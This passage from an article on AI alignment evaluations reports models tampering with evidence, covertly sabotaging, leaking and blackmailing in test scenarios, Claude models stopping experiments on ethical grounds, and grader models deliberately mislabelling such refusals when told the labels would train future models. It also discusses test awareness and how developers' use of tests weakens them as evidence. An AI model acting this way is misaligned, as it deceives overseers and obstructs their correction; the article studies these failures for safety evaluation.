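The models rank differently in other scenarios. In one, a founder who is closing his company asks an agent to tell investors how much money they will receive. The company's files show that he has paid himself $35,000, and he later asks the agent to tidy the records. DeepSeek V4 tampered with evidence in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, Gemini 3.1 Pro in six, and Sonnet 4.6 in none. The researchers had developed their scenarios mostly against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, yet Opus 4.5 tampered in only two runs. Developing a scenario against a model therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will fail it often, so readers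 can't correct for the bias by discounting the results for those models.

In the scenario about a misleading safety claim, no model directly leaked confidential information in more than three of 20 runs. Opus 4.5 never did so in the final version. It had leaked more often in earlier versions, where a human colleague was more active, so its score depended on which version the evaluators chose as final.

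Das and colleagues discarded runs in which the model suspected a test. Doing the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the sabotage scenario would hardly have changed the rate of covert sabotage, but it would have left reviewers with only four examples to study instead of 11.

Lynch and colleagues present their cases as early warning signs. They say the next step is to build fixed, shared scenarios that don't favour any developer's models. Shared scenarios would make comparisons fairer, but developers could also train on them, as Anthropic trained on situations resembling the blackmail test.

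### Removing the artificial features one at a time

Evaluators don't have to choose between counting an unrealistic failure and throwing it away. They can use it to look for a realistic one:

1. List the features of the input that real use would probably lack.
2. Remove or soften one feature, leave the others alone, and run the test again.
3. Record the new rate, even if it has hardly changed.
4. If the behaviour stops, put the feature back to confirm that it was the cause.
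5. Continue until the behaviour stops for good or the remaining input could plausibly occur in deployment.

If the behaviour disappears when evaluators remove the first artificial detail, the critics have a good case that the test created it. But if it persists in an ordinary-looking version, evaluators have found a failure they would have missed by excluding unrealistic inputs from the start.

Lynch and colleagues did something close to this with models used as graders. While reading audit transcripts, they had noticed a Claude model wrongly labelling conversations in which another Claude model had delayed or stopped an experiment. They then collected 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked various models whether Claude had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always no, but they also warned the models in the prompt that developers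 would use transcripts labelled "no" to train future models not to behave this way.

Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. The rate fell to 27.8% when the researchers removed the warning, and to 16.7% when they reversed it so that the wrong label would discourage refusals. The reversal makes it much harder to argue that the extra sentence had simply confused the model.

For four other Claude models, they also removed the remaining sentence, which said that the model was a classifier in a training pipeline.

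| Model | Wrong labels with both sentences | Without the warning | Without either sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% | 15.6% |
| Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% | 18.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% | 51.1% |

Most of the effect came from the warning. Removing the other sentence made a statistically significant difference only for Opus 4.7. The remaining errors often came from a loose definition, under which some models counted a refusal as compliance with a higher rule. With a stricter definition and the warning still in place, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but it returned no valid label in 75.6% of attempts, mostly because it declined to choose.

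A real grading prompt could easily explain what the labels are for, so the experiment gives developers a specific thing to look for and delete. The problem also appeared in longer tasks. When Petri's auditor had to label the model it had just tested, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs with the warning, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in seven of ten. With the warning reversed, three models made no such errors in 30 runs.

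Das and colleagues' results can be read as a similar series. Harmful goals passed from one agent to the next in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal, and in 18% when the prompt described only the agent's values. The effect disappeared in a control without the misaligned prompt. One of the milder prompts told an agent with an impossible task that it was "slow to accept that anything is impossible". People give similar instructions to coding agents they leave running overnight, so those agents would be a good place to look for the effect in real products.

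Removing features one at a time can also mislead. In the original blackmail study, either a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals was enough to produce blackmail. A tester who removed only the threat, then only the conflict, could wrongly conclude that neither mattered much. Testing combinations of features avoids this mistake but soon requires many runs. Five features have 32 combinations, which take 640 runs at 20 runs each, and even then a drop from 11 failures to seven could easily be chance.

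Gibberish suffixes can stop working when they lose a single token, so evaluators usually do better to replace the artificial part than to delete it. They could substitute ordinary text that might also draw attention away from the request, such as a long list of formatting instructions.

### Release decisions

Findings from these searches already affect how developers train and assess models before release. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic first ran an alignment assessment during training with the Claude 4 family, and that the assessment revealed several problems, including misconduct by agents. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research.

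Anthropic cautions that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The absolute scores depend on how many of the scenarios could plausibly bring out the behaviour, which it calls "largely arbitrary". For example, a model that misbehaves in 20% of such scenarios will score 10% on a set in which they make up half and 2% on a set in which they make up a tenth. A realism filter that removes these scenarios can therefore make a model look safer without changing it.

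A developer can also weaken the evidence by using the tests to decide when a model is ready. Nostalgebraist objects that if a company keeps working on a model until it passes, the released version is certain to pass, but the result may no longer be evidence that it is aligned. A model with a hidden fault becomes almost as likely to pass as a model without one. Tests that the developer did not use during training avoid part of this problem, which is why Kutasov and colleagues' broader assessment was more informative than another perfect score on blackmail tests.

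This dispute has continued with newer models. Google DeepMind concluded in its safety reports for two Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, that the models were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm. On 16 November 2026, Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman argued on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that the reports did not show that the risk of losing control of the models was low. Their objection is to the evidence, so it could be right even if both models are safe.

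Developers have a better answer to critics who dismiss failures found in testing than to critics who distrust tests that found none. Evan Hubinger argues that blackmail is a failure of safety training even in an unrealistic scenario, which is a good reason to fix the failure before release. But his argument doesn't help a developer who wants to conclude that severe harm is unlikely because tests found no failures. That developer would have to show that the tests covered the situations the model will face, or that other safeguards would prevent serious damage in situations the tests missed.
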